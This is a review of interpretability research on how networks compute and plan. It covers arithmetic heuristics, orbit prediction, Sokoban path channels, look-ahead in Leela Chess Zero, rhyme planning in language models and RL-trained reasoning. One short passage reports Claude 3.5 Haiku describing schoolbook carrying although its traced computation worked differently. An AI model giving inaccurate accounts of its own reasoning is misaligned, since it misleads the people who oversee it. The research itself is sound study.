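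A person who carries digits from column to column can use the same procedure for 20-digit numbers, but a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with those. Accuracy should therefore fall unevenly as sums move away from those that were common in training. Nikankin and colleagues didn't test this, since nearly all their experiments used numbers up to 300. Their models also date from 2024 or earlier and gave their answers immediately. A model that writes out its working can carry digits in its written steps, even if its one-step arithmetic relies on heuristics.

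### A model's description of its own method

Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the total, while another used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. The model combined the two results to get 95.

When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and carrying the 1. It had presumably learned this explanation from people's descriptions of addition, and developed the two paths by training on sums. Nothing in training required the explanation to match the calculation, so a model's account of its method is weak evidence of how it calculates.

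Whether a network carries digits or combines the two paths would affect how well we expect it to add longer numbers. Carrying works for numbers of any length. With the two paths, the rough estimate has to be within about 5 of the true total to pick out the right number ending in 5. That is fairly easy for a total near 95, but a total near 9,500 requires about a hundred times the relative precision, unless other paths supply the middle digits.

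### Orbits without gravity

A network can also make very accurate predictions without using the law that generated its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated planets orbiting suns according to Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. After training on 10 million sequences, its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

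Such accuracy doesn't require knowing about gravity. Kepler predicted the planets' positions from the geometry of ellipses decades before Newton explained them with forces. To find out which kind of knowledge the network had, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further on new tasks and looked at how it generalised. They call this an inductive bias probe, although it doesn't involve reading the network's activations. A network that already represents masses, distances and velocities should easily learn quantities that depend on them.

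One of these quantities was the force between a planet and its sun, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. After training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. The team then trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities produced the correct law every time.

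The five formulas don't show that the network contains five laws. A program that searches for formulas will return one even when the predictions are mostly noise, and Vafa and colleagues say only that the network behaves as if it used different laws.

Force is also an imperfect test because a planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, but the force on it does. In principle the sun's slight wobble reveals the planet's mass, but the positions given to the network were rounded to about 0.014 of the Earth–Sun distance, and Jupiter moves our Sun by only about 0.005 of that distance. The network may therefore have had little information about planets' masses. This can't explain the whole failure, since three of the five formulas also leave out distance, which is easy to work out from the positions.

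This experiment doesn't show why the network failed to recover the law, and *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) starts from that question. The network's layout may be part of the reason. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a different kind of network did recover Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data, after its designers built the laws of motion into it.

The practical difference should appear under new conditions. The simulations left out the pull of planets on each other, so every planet followed an ellipse around its sun. Someone who knew Newton's law could calculate how a massive second planet would bend the path of the first. A network that had only learned to continue ellipses would have no basis for that calculation, and nobody could predict this failure from its 99.99% score on ordinary solar systems.

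Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in networks trained on records of the board game Othello. The networks' preferred moves were legal at least about 90% of the time. But when the team further trained one network to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places while still getting the set of legal moves right. It seemed to have kept only as much information about the board as it needed to choose a legal move. The networks also tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same moves. This doesn't matter for suggesting legal moves, but it makes such a network a poor starting point for tasks such as judging which player has more pieces.

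## Finding search and planning inside game-playing networks

Unlike arithmetic, games reward a network for comparing courses of action, because a move that looks good now may lose later. Researchers have looked for this comparison most closely in two networks, one that plays the puzzle game Sokoban and one that plays chess. Both networks hold information about their future moves and use it. In the Sokoban network, researchers have traced most of the route from that information to the chosen move. They know less about the chess network, whose last layers sometimes discard the right move after earlier layers have found it.

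### A Sokoban network that gains from waiting

In Sokoban, a player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and a single careless push can make the level unsolvable. The standard levels have four boxes and four targets in an 8-by-8 area.

Guez and colleagues trained a network to play Sokoban in 2019. They gave it neither a model of the game nor a planner (a hand-written procedure that tries out moves in such a model). The network is recurrent, meaning it carries activations from one step to the next, and it runs its three layers three times before each move. Its training reward was 10 points for solving a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and −0.1 for every step.

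The network rivalled systems with built-in planners. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that giving the network more time, by having it process the opening position ten times before moving, raised its solve rate by 4.7%. This behaviour alone doesn't show whether the network plans, because we'd expect a planner to improve with more time, but a network of heuristics might also need several passes to finish its work.

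### Reading a plan and rewriting it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that to count as planning, a network must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them.

To look for plans, they trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction in which a box would next leave it, if one ever did, and the direction from which the player would next step onto it. The correct labels depend on what the network does later, so the team let it play each level to the end before labelling the squares. A probe with only 160 weights, given the activations for a single square, predicted these labels far better than a similar probe given the board itself.

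When the team drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, a short route appeared first, turned out to be blocked, and was replaced by a longer one. These are selected examples, but a measurement over 1,000 levels supports them. When the team made the network stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra passes through its layers, the plan in its activations predicted its later actions more and more accurately.

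The team then changed the network's plans by editing its activations. In 200 levels, the player could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one, and the network normally took the short one. The team added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations for squares on the short path, and added its direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long path. The network then solved the level by the long path in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer edited. Adding random directions of similar size worked in about 30% of cases. In another 200 levels, the team redirected a box instead of the player and succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random directions.

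These edits show that the network acts on the plan in its activations, but not how it chose its original plan, because the researchers wrote the replacement themselves.

### Channels that hold future moves

Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the answer in the weights of a network with the same design, trained for 2 billion steps. Its three layers contain 96 channels, each a map with one activation for every square of the board. The team inspected them all and found 59 that they call path channels, of which 20 track the future movements of boxes, 10 track the player's, and 29 combine several directions. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box will move right from that square, so researchers can read the plan without a probe.

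Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover steps further ahead. The network needs both when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. The long-term channel holds the later push until the earlier one is over, then passes it to the short-term channel.

To check these labels, the team erased what a channel had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current board. This removes the channel's memory but leaves its immediate calculations intact. Erasing the path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't explain the gap, since erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

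They also edited channels in 10,000 game situations, trying each time to make the network take a different action that they had picked.

| What the team edited | How often the network took the chosen action |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels that cover the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box and player path channels | 88.1% |
| Box path channels only | 86.3% |
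| Player path channels only | 53.2% |
| Directions from a box probe | 82.5% |
| Directions from a player probe | 20.7% |

The next-action channels score highest because they come just before the output. The player channels score lower partly because they affect the next action only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the test also included cases where the player was. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the probes did worse than the channels because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

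### How a path grows

The network builds paths with kernels, which are small grids of weights that it applies in the same way at every square. A kernel can pass activation from a square to its neighbours.

1. One set of kernels detects boxes and targets and places the first few moves beside them.
2. Extension kernels lengthen each path by a square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Those that continue straight on are stronger than those that turn, so a path tends to turn only when it can't continue.
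3. Walls and targets add negative values, which stop a path from running through them.
4. The extension kernels also spread negative values. If a path runs into a wall, the negative value travels back along it and erases it.
5. Where two directions remain possible at the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger is left.

In the drawing below, B is a box, T is a target and # is a wall. Each arrow shows which way the network plans to push a box off that square. The example is invented and simplified, and it assumes the player has room to stand behind the box for each push.

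```
Level          Start          Extend         Prune

B  .  .  .     →↓ .  .  .     →↓ →  →  ↓     →  →  →  ↓
.  .  .  .     .  .  .  ↓     ↓  .  .  ↓     .  .  .  ↓
.  #  .  T     .  #  →  T     →  #  →  T     .  #  .  T
```

At the start, the box could go right or down, and two arrows lead into the target. The path along the top then meets the one growing back from the target. The path down the left side turns right and runs into the wall. No path can grow back from the arrow to the left of the target, because the wall is behind it. Negative values spread from the wall along both dead ends, which leaves one route of five pushes.

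A small lead is enough to decide the competition between two directions. Suppose that "right" has strength 0.6 at the box's square, "down" has 0.5, and in each round each direction's strength falls by half of the other's. After one round the strengths are 0.35 and 0.20, and after two they are 0.25 and 0.025. In the third round, "down" falls below zero. The team tested this on a level with two equally good routes. Normally one route soon eliminated the other, but when they removed the kernels linking the two directions, both routes stayed active.

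Taufeeque and colleagues also tested the pruning. On one large level, the path growing back from the target hit a wall, and the network then erased it and found another. When they made the negative values at the wall positive, the network kept the bad path and planned to push the box through the wall. They repeated this edit in situations from 512 other levels where a path had faded next to a negative value. The edit kept the path from fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but only 48.9% for short-term ones. They think the second figure is low because negative values in short-term channels also serve other purposes, such as the competition between directions.

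### What the mechanism predicts

The network loses a little reward with each step, so shorter routes are better. It seems to choose short routes without measuring their lengths. A short route usually connects the box to the target first, and it then suppresses the other routes.

Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network choose badly. They set up a level with routes of 7 and 13 steps and started the network with both routes already drawn, except for the last two squares of each. The network chose the 13-step route because that route reached the target with a stronger activation. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one was missing two, the network chose the shorter route.

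The mechanism also explains a failure on large levels. The network was trained on 10-by-10 grids (including the border walls), and on a 40-by-40 level its paths faded after 10 to 15 squares. When the researchers multiplied the weights that update and maintain the path activations by a constant, the paths reached further and the network solved the level. The paper's main text gives the constant as 1.4, but the appendix reports that 1.2 solved the level and that with 1.4 the plan got stuck in a loop. In either case, a single change based on the proposed mechanism fixed the problem without further training, which is strong evidence that the mechanism is right.

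Four more networks, trained from other seeds, had the same kinds of path channels and extension kernels, and most clearly showed the competition between directions. In the original network, that competition emerged after 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training.

### Whether the Sokoban network is an optimiser

The Sokoban network does well on the test for a learned optimiser because it keeps several routes active at once, selects among them, and switches when researchers alter their strengths. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser and shows that such agents exist.

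The case for internal search is very good, but the case for an explicitly represented objective, which the 2019 definition also requires, is weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path activations to a value function, an estimate of how much reward an action will lead to. Targets supply positive values, obstacles supply negative ones, and the extension kernels spread both along the routes. But these values leave out the penalty for each step, and the network selects square by square, without a total score for a finished plan. An objective certainly guides this process, but whether the network represents it explicitly depends on how strictly we read "explicitly".

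The maze version of the test depends on editing the network's representation of a route's length. The Sokoban network has no such representation, but it does compare routes, using the strength of each path's activations. The test therefore has to allow for whatever quantity a network uses to choose.

Taufeeque and colleagues don't know what makes the network sometimes switch from one box to another and then return to the first. Moving the player by one square can also change the network's plan for no good reason. The detailed account covers only this network design and this game. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a non-recurrent network that plays Sokoban and in a recurrent one that plays a version of Pac-Man, but leave open whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

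### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a hand-written search program. One part of the network, called the policy, gives each legal move a probability. The search program uses these to decide which lines of play to explore, and training adjusts the policy to match the moves that the search visited most. The policy therefore learns to predict the result of a search, and it might do so by running a search inside the network.

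*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the policy with the search program switched off. The policy alone still reached a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess. The network has 15 layers and keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores for a particular square.

The team collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version didn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6 (the key move), Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4 (the follow-up). A network that looks ahead should represent the follow-up while choosing the key move.

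The first experiment used activation patching. The team made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that greatly affected Leela's answer but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the follow-up lands reduced the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. The most sensitive of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the key move's destination, gave an average reduction of 0.55, which would take 50% to 37%.

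They also found an attention head that often carries information from the follow-up's square to the key move's square. They set that connection, one of about 1.5 million attention values, to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the key move's log odds fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

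Other heads connect squares the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. When the follow-up was a rook move, for example, the team stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land, so the network could not use those heads to compute what the rook could do from there. In 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions, blocking the heads for the relevant piece cut the log odds by at least 1.5. A simple probe also predicted the follow-up with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when the team trained it on a network with random weights.

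The patching and ablation results show that Leela uses this information. But Jenner and colleagues deliberately chose hard positions that Leela solves, so the results don't measure how often it looks ahead in ordinary play. They also followed a single line in each puzzle, and they acknowledge that they didn't test whether Leela compares several lines, which separates search from merely looking ahead.

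### Longer lines and alternatives

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these experiments to longer puzzles. He found signs of Leela's own third and fourth moves, counting the key move as its first. The fourth is the seventh move of the line, counting both sides' moves. The evidence was weaker for later moves, and the probe's accuracy for the fourth move was low, though still better than on a random network.

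The attention head that Jenner and colleagues found also carries information back from these later moves, but only in certain patterns. Its effect is largest when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and Leela's next move is to a different square. It also matters more in positions that lead to checkmate, while another head matters more in other positions. A single general search routine would not have to treat these cases differently, so the result suggests a set of more specialised mechanisms, each working at several distances into the future.

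Cruz also tested whether Leela compares lines of play. He used 609 puzzles in which Leela divided its probability about equally between two good moves, each with its own follow-up. Disrupting the activations for one line's follow-up square often made Leela more likely to choose the other line's first move. This is the best evidence so far that Leela compares possible futures, but Cruz says he can't determine whether it is planning or using sophisticated pattern matching. A network with two learned patterns, each including a follow-up square, might respond the same way if the disruption stopped one pattern from matching the position.

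### Right answers that the last layer discards

Leela may not play the move it finds by looking ahead. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025, revised 2026) examined how Leela's choice develops from layer to layer. To find the move the network would choose if it stopped at a given layer, they cancelled the contributions of all later layers and passed the result to the normal output stage.

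Play improves with depth, most of all near the last layer. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the one that stopped at the next-to-last layer was rated 1,670 and the full network 2,268. On some puzzles, though, an intermediate layer ranked the right move first, but the final output ranked a different move first.

Using nearly the same criteria as Jenner and colleagues, the team found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. They kept a puzzle only if Leela gave the winning line's next move a probability above 50% at each later position, so in every case it could finish the win once given the first move.

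In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, and about three quarters of the right moves give check. In 68.3% of cases, Leela instead chose a quiet move, meaning one that neither captures nor gives check. Nearly half of the solutions end in checkmate, and about half of those take only two moves. The network has a separate output that estimates the chance of winning, and in 97.0% of the puzzles this estimate was higher after the right move than after the move Leela chose.

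Intermediate layers might have picked some of these moves by luck, because the earlier layers favour captures and checks, which are common in puzzle solutions. To test for look-ahead, the team repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The follow-up's square was again unusually important. Cutting the single attention connection again lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. The probe predicted the follow-up with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

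So the network clearly used look-ahead in many forgotten puzzles, although these results don't show that look-ahead found the right move in all 8,648. The team also tested the puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the right move still ranked first at the next-to-last layer. In 29.9% of them, cutting the connection meant the move no longer ranked first. In the rest, the information may have taken another route, or simpler heuristics may have been enough.

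The network often stops ranking the right move first only at the very end of its computation. In 63.4% of the puzzles where it had the right move first and then lost it, that move was still first after the last attention step, with only one block of neurons left.

### Whether the training objective was at fault

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether training had taught Leela to prefer the quiet moves. Its policy learns to match a search, so this could have happened if the search also avoided the sacrifices. The researchers ran the search from the training procedure on the forgotten puzzles. It spent an average of 93.1% of its visits on the right move, and that move was the most visited in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the objective would have favoured the solution.

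A network that has seen many games in which safe moves work well may also prefer them in rare positions where they are wrong. This would be a learned heuristic that fails out of distribution. Such positions probably never came up in training, which would explain why training did not correct the preference.

To test the explanation, the team measured how each layer's preferred moves affected king safety and threats, using scoring terms from Stockfish 8, an older hand-designed chess engine. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while later layers increasingly favoured safe ones. The researchers then used positions from ordinary games to find the direction in Leela's activations that made it give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats, and shifted the activations the opposite way just before the final layer.

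On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, steering raised Leela's solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4%. The team chose the steering strength on half of the puzzles and measured this result on the other half. With the strength that worked best on the full set, Leela solved 519 puzzles it had failed without steering and failed 129 it had solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. Steering in random directions had much less effect.

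This is good evidence that a preference for safety causes many of the errors. It is weaker evidence that steering only uncovers answers the network had already found, because steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Steering towards attack may help with puzzles in general, since their solutions are usually attacking moves. For the same reason, the result isn't evidence that the steered network would play better in whole games.

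Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They don't know how the network implements its preference for safety. They ran their causal experiments on only one version of Leela, although forgotten puzzles occur in others. They also used Stockfish's scoring terms as stand-ins for concepts that Leela may represent quite differently.

### What the override costs

In normal use, the search program can rescue a move that the policy has rejected, but this takes time. At each step, the search follows the move with the highest value of

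Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

where Q is the average result found so far, P is the policy's probability for the move, and c is a number that controls how much the search explores.

Suppose c is 1.5 and there are two moves. The quiet move has a Q of 0.3, and the winning sacrifice, which the search hasn't tried yet, starts with a provisional value of 0.1. If the policy gives the sacrifice 40% and the quiet move 60%, the search tries the sacrifice after two visits to the quiet move. If the policy gives the sacrifice only 5.8%, as Leela did in one forgotten puzzle, and the quiet move the other 94.2%, the search visits the quiet move 28 times before it tries the sacrifice. (The other numbers are invented.)

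The team found the same effect in the real engine. With enough search, the engine solved forgotten puzzles, but it needed more search when using the final layer's probabilities than when using the previous layer's. The final layer helped on puzzles that the policy already solved, so removing it would be a bad fix, as the tournament ratings also suggest.

### Whether Leela is an optimiser

By the same test, Leela is a less clear case than the Sokoban network. It represents future moves, and changing those representations changes what it plays. Cruz's experiment suggests that it represents at least two competing lines. But researchers haven't found where Leela represents how well each line turns out, or shown that it chooses by comparing those results.

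Researchers would need to find such a representation before they could run the equivalent of the maze test on Leela. Patching a whole square would not be enough, because it changes everything the network stores there.

Even if Leela passed, knowing that it searches wouldn't be enough to predict its moves. When the winning move is a sacrifice, we'd also need to know how strongly the last layer favours safe moves, and nobody has yet worked out how that layer selects a move.

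## Finding planning in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. As with a chess network, we can ask whether later choices affect the current one. But a language model can plan in two places. It can hold a plan in its activations while it writes something else, which researchers call latent planning, or it can write the plan out and read it back as input. Researchers have to look inside the model to find a latent plan. They can read a written plan directly, but they still have to check that the model uses it.

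### Two conditions for a latent plan

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for latent planning. The model must have an internal representation of a word or idea that causes it to write that word later, with at least one other token in between, which Hanna and Ameisen call forward planning. The same representation must also cause the model to write words that lead up to the planned one, which they call backward planning.

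Suppose a model completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". It may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This would meet the first condition. But the second condition probably fails, because the model could write "is" without having looked up the capital.

Neither condition requires the model to compare alternatives, so a latent plan in this sense involves much less than the internal search that researchers found in the Sokoban network.

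### How "accountant" produces "an"

Hanna and Ameisen's main test uses prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant". Because "a" is much more common than "an", a model will write "an" reliably only if the upcoming noun affects its choice of article.

They studied Qwen-3, a family of open models, and used transcoders to break down the models' activations. A transcoder is a separate network that imitates one layer of neurons using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Most features respond to something recognisable. In the version with 14 billion weights (14B), the computation runs roughly as follows.

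1. At the word "is", features for accounting are already active.
2. They activate features that make "accountant" more likely.
3. These activate features that favour "an".
4. The model writes "an", and then "accountant".

The full test set had 353 nouns that take "a" and 105 that take "an". A model that always wrote "a" would score 77%, so the results for "an" are the informative ones.

| Size of Qwen-3 | Success when the answer is "an" | Active features for the planned noun |
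|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | none, as they always write "a" | very few |
| 4B and 8B | partial, and better with size | many when the model is right, fewer when it is wrong |
| 14B | above 80% | many in both cases |

In a similar test with sums about animals, the small models calculated the right number but wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog", so a failure to calculate the answer doesn't explain their errors.

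To test whether the features affect the choice of article, Hanna and Ameisen set them to zero in cases the model got right. This made "an" less likely where it was correct and had almost no effect on "a". In cases the model got wrong, they multiplied the features by five, which made "an" much more likely where it belonged. Boosting random features didn't help. The boost also worked on the 4B and 8B models, so these models seem to have the same mechanism but often fail to activate it strongly enough.

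Planning features, such as those for "accountant", work largely through intermediate features, as the account above requires. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the planning features but froze all the others, most of the effect disappeared. If the "accountant" features pushed the output towards "an" directly, because the two words often appear together, most of the effect would have remained.

This is convincing evidence of planning, but only over a distance of one word. The ability also doesn't extend evenly to other languages. With Spanish nouns, the models chose the feminine article "la" correctly at most 60% of the time, few planning features were active, and changing them had little effect. With ten Chinese sentences that each needed a particular measure word (comparable to "loaf" in "a loaf of bread"), swapping the planning features between sentences produced the expected new measure word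 in up to 52% of cases. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting where planning most reduces their training loss.

### Planning a rhyme

A rhyming couplet requires a longer plan, because the second line has to make sense and also end on the right sound. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku continued a first line ending in "grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it started the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature led the model to write a line about a "powerful habit" instead, so the planned word had also affected the words before it.

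The Anthropic team then inserted features for either "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. One of these lines, "Upon the meadow's verdant green", leads up to its last word, but another, "who tried to be helpful and green", doesn't, so the 70% figure measures only forward planning. The evidence for backward planning comes from individual examples, and the team found features for planned words in only about half the poems it investigated.

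Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same kind of planning in Qwen-3 and found much less. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time. When they replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those for another sound, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, so forward planning was present. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from two versions of the second line, one written under this steering and one written normally, and had the steered model complete both. It produced the new rhyme about equally often, so the words written under steering hadn't made that rhyme more likely.

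The model seems to write most of the line without preparing for the rhyme. Near the end, features that detect an approaching line ending direct its attention back to the first line, where it retrieves the rhyming sound. In a small minority of couplets, the 14B model did use features for a specific word to prepare a short phrase such as "in the night". When the researchers boosted features like these in ordinary prose, at most 10% of the outputs met all three conditions: they contained the word, stayed coherent and had preceding words that were adapted to fit it.

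Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive result with 23 open models, including Qwen-3, that had between 1 and 32 billion weights. They steered each model from one rhyme towards another at the end of the first line. After the model wrote the second line, they deleted its last word, removed the first line and the steering, and had the model supply a new last word. If that word still belonged to the intended rhyme more often than chance, the rest of the line must have favoured that rhyme. All 23 models passed this test without steering, and lines written under steering favoured the new rhyme about as strongly as normal lines had favoured the old one.

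A model could pass this test without planning if its second line just continued the first line's subject. Lines that end in "night" or "light" are often about darkness, and so are the lines that follow them. Steering reduces this problem because the first line stays the same, but a steering direction computed from two sets of lines may capture their meaning as well as their sound. Maar and colleagues' question-answering test is less vulnerable to this problem. Steering a model from an answer such as "eye" towards "heart" shifted its choice from "an" to "a" before it wrote the noun.

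### Where the plan is

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked which position in the text holds the rhyme information a model uses. They applied activation patching to 14 open models, using pairs of first lines that differed only in their last word, such as "doom" and "dread".

Copying activations at the last word changed the rhyme in most models. Copying at the line break worked in only one.

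| Model | New rhyme after copying all layers at the last word | New rhyme after copying all layers at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

In Gemma-3-27B, the information moves to the line break around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced this mostly to five attention heads. Changing what these heads carried from the last word to the line break produced the new rhyme 57% of the time. Replacing everything stored at the line break in a single layer did so at most 63% of the time. These percentages are imprecise because they come from only five pairs of lines, but the difference between the models is too large to be explained by the small sample.

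A successful change at the last word is fairly weak evidence of planning. A model that improvised until the final word would still look back at the word it had to rhyme with, so changing its record of that word would change the rhyme. The failures at the line break don't show that Qwen and Llama never plan, because the models could read a plan from somewhere else. Ma and Rui didn't test whether the words before the rhyme prepared for it.

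### Models, tasks and methods

The studies disagree about more than one thing, and the disagreements have different causes.

| Study | Models | Can researchers change the rhyme in advance? | Do earlier words prepare for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | yes | yes, in examples |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, up to 14B | yes, in larger models | little sign of it |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models | yes | yes, weaker in small models |
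| Ma and Rui | 14 open models | yes, in most | not tested |

The location of the rhyme information depends on the model. Ma and Rui got the same pattern with steering as with patching, and Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. Claude 3.5 Haiku resembles these two models.

Qwen-3 14B plans well when choosing "an" before "accountant", but hardly at all when writing a couplet. The type of task explains this difference, since Hanna and Ameisen used the same kind of transcoder analysis for both.

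Both groups tested Qwen-3, so their disagreement over backward planning probably comes mostly from their methods. Maar and colleagues hid the rhyme and tested whether the line alone still suggested it. Their test may count staying on the same subject as planning. Hanna and Ameisen left the steering on, which gave the model another source for the rhyme. This could hide a small contribution from the line, so their test can miss weak planning. Running both tests on the same couplets would show how much of the disagreement remains. For now, it's reasonable to believe that open models of this size often choose a rhyme sound early, and that the sound has at most a modest influence on the rest of the line.

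### Why a successful probe is not proof of a plan

Ma and Rui also trained probes to predict the upcoming rhyme word from activations at the line break. The probes worked in the largest Qwen and Llama models, even though copying activations at that position had almost no effect. This is probably because the line break collects information from the word before it through attention, whether or not the model later uses that copy.

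A probe can predict a model's later words even when the model doesn't need to plan them. For example, if a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe can predict "6" from the model's activations at "0" because the sequence is fixed.

Hanna and Ameisen tested a more realistic case by prompting models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. They trained probes to predict the animal from the last token of the prompt. For Llama-3-8B, the probes scored 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then replaced every activation at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases and usually still produced the original one. The sentences were also too general to count as preparation for a particular animal, since a fox, a cat or a squirrel could be "small" and "curious".

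The experiment shows that the information the probe read at the last token wasn't enough to determine the choice. It doesn't rule out a plan spread over several tokens, because the replacement left the rest of the original prompt in place and a model could have recovered the original animal from there.

### Reinforcement learning and written plans

Models can avoid many of these difficulties by reasoning in text, because each step they write becomes input for the next. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper in *Nature* from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes how the company trained models to do this with little instruction about the steps. According to Science News, the models received a reward of 1 for a correct answer to a maths or coding problem and 0 otherwise. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) reports that they were also rewarded for following the required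 format, but not for the content of their reasoning.

Such a reward can still encourage a model to check its work. In an invented example, a model's first attempt is right half the time. When it checks, it notices 60% of its errors, corrects half of those, and leaves its right answers unchanged. Its accuracy rises to 50% + 50% × 0.6 × 0.5 = 65%. Responses that include a check earn the reward more often, so training makes the words that begin a check more probable. Backtracking, where the model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another, can become more common in the same way. Both make responses longer.

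DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first version of R1, by reinforcement learning alone. A summary on Atopia Wiki reports that R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training and that its use of "wait" rose suddenly, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment". According to Nature Asia, R1-Zero scored 77.9% on a maths benchmark, and the finished R1, which had further supervised training, scored 79.8%. Scientific American reports that after peer review the team toned down its use of human terms to describe the model. This was sensible, because using "wait" more often doesn't show that a model has found an error.

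### Whether training creates these habits

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that nobody programmed these behaviours. Nobody programmed the habits of the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) either, and researchers disagree about how much of this behaviour the base model already had.

One argument for amplification is that a model earns a reward only for a solution it produces, so training has nothing to reinforce if the model never finds one. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, cite three earlier studies as further support. Gandhi and colleagues (2025) found backtracking and checking in base models, and Venhoff and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models mainly learn when to use such behaviours. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that base models catch up with their trained versions if both get enough attempts at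 each problem.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea directly by comparing a 4-billion-weight Qwen-3 base model with a version they had trained on maths problems with checkable answers. On 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, training raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. The average response grew from 3,248 to 6,504 tokens, and uses of "Wait" rose from 0.3 to 5.7 per response.

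The base model then wrote the solutions with occasional help from the trained model. When the two models' top choices for the next token matched, the base model continued as usual. When they differed, which happened at about 4% of tokens, the base model used the trained model's choice.

| Who writes the solution | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
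| The same, plus its own top choice wherever the two models differ | 14.7% |
| Base model with the trained model's choice wherever they differ | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

Four percent of the tokens recovered about 90% of the improvement, and the first word alone, copied from the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35%. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules didn't reproduce the benefit of the later choices, which suggests that training taught the model when to reconsider and how to continue.

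With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems at least once, and the trained model solved 61.4%. Training had therefore made the model more reliable on single attempts but had made its attempts less varied.

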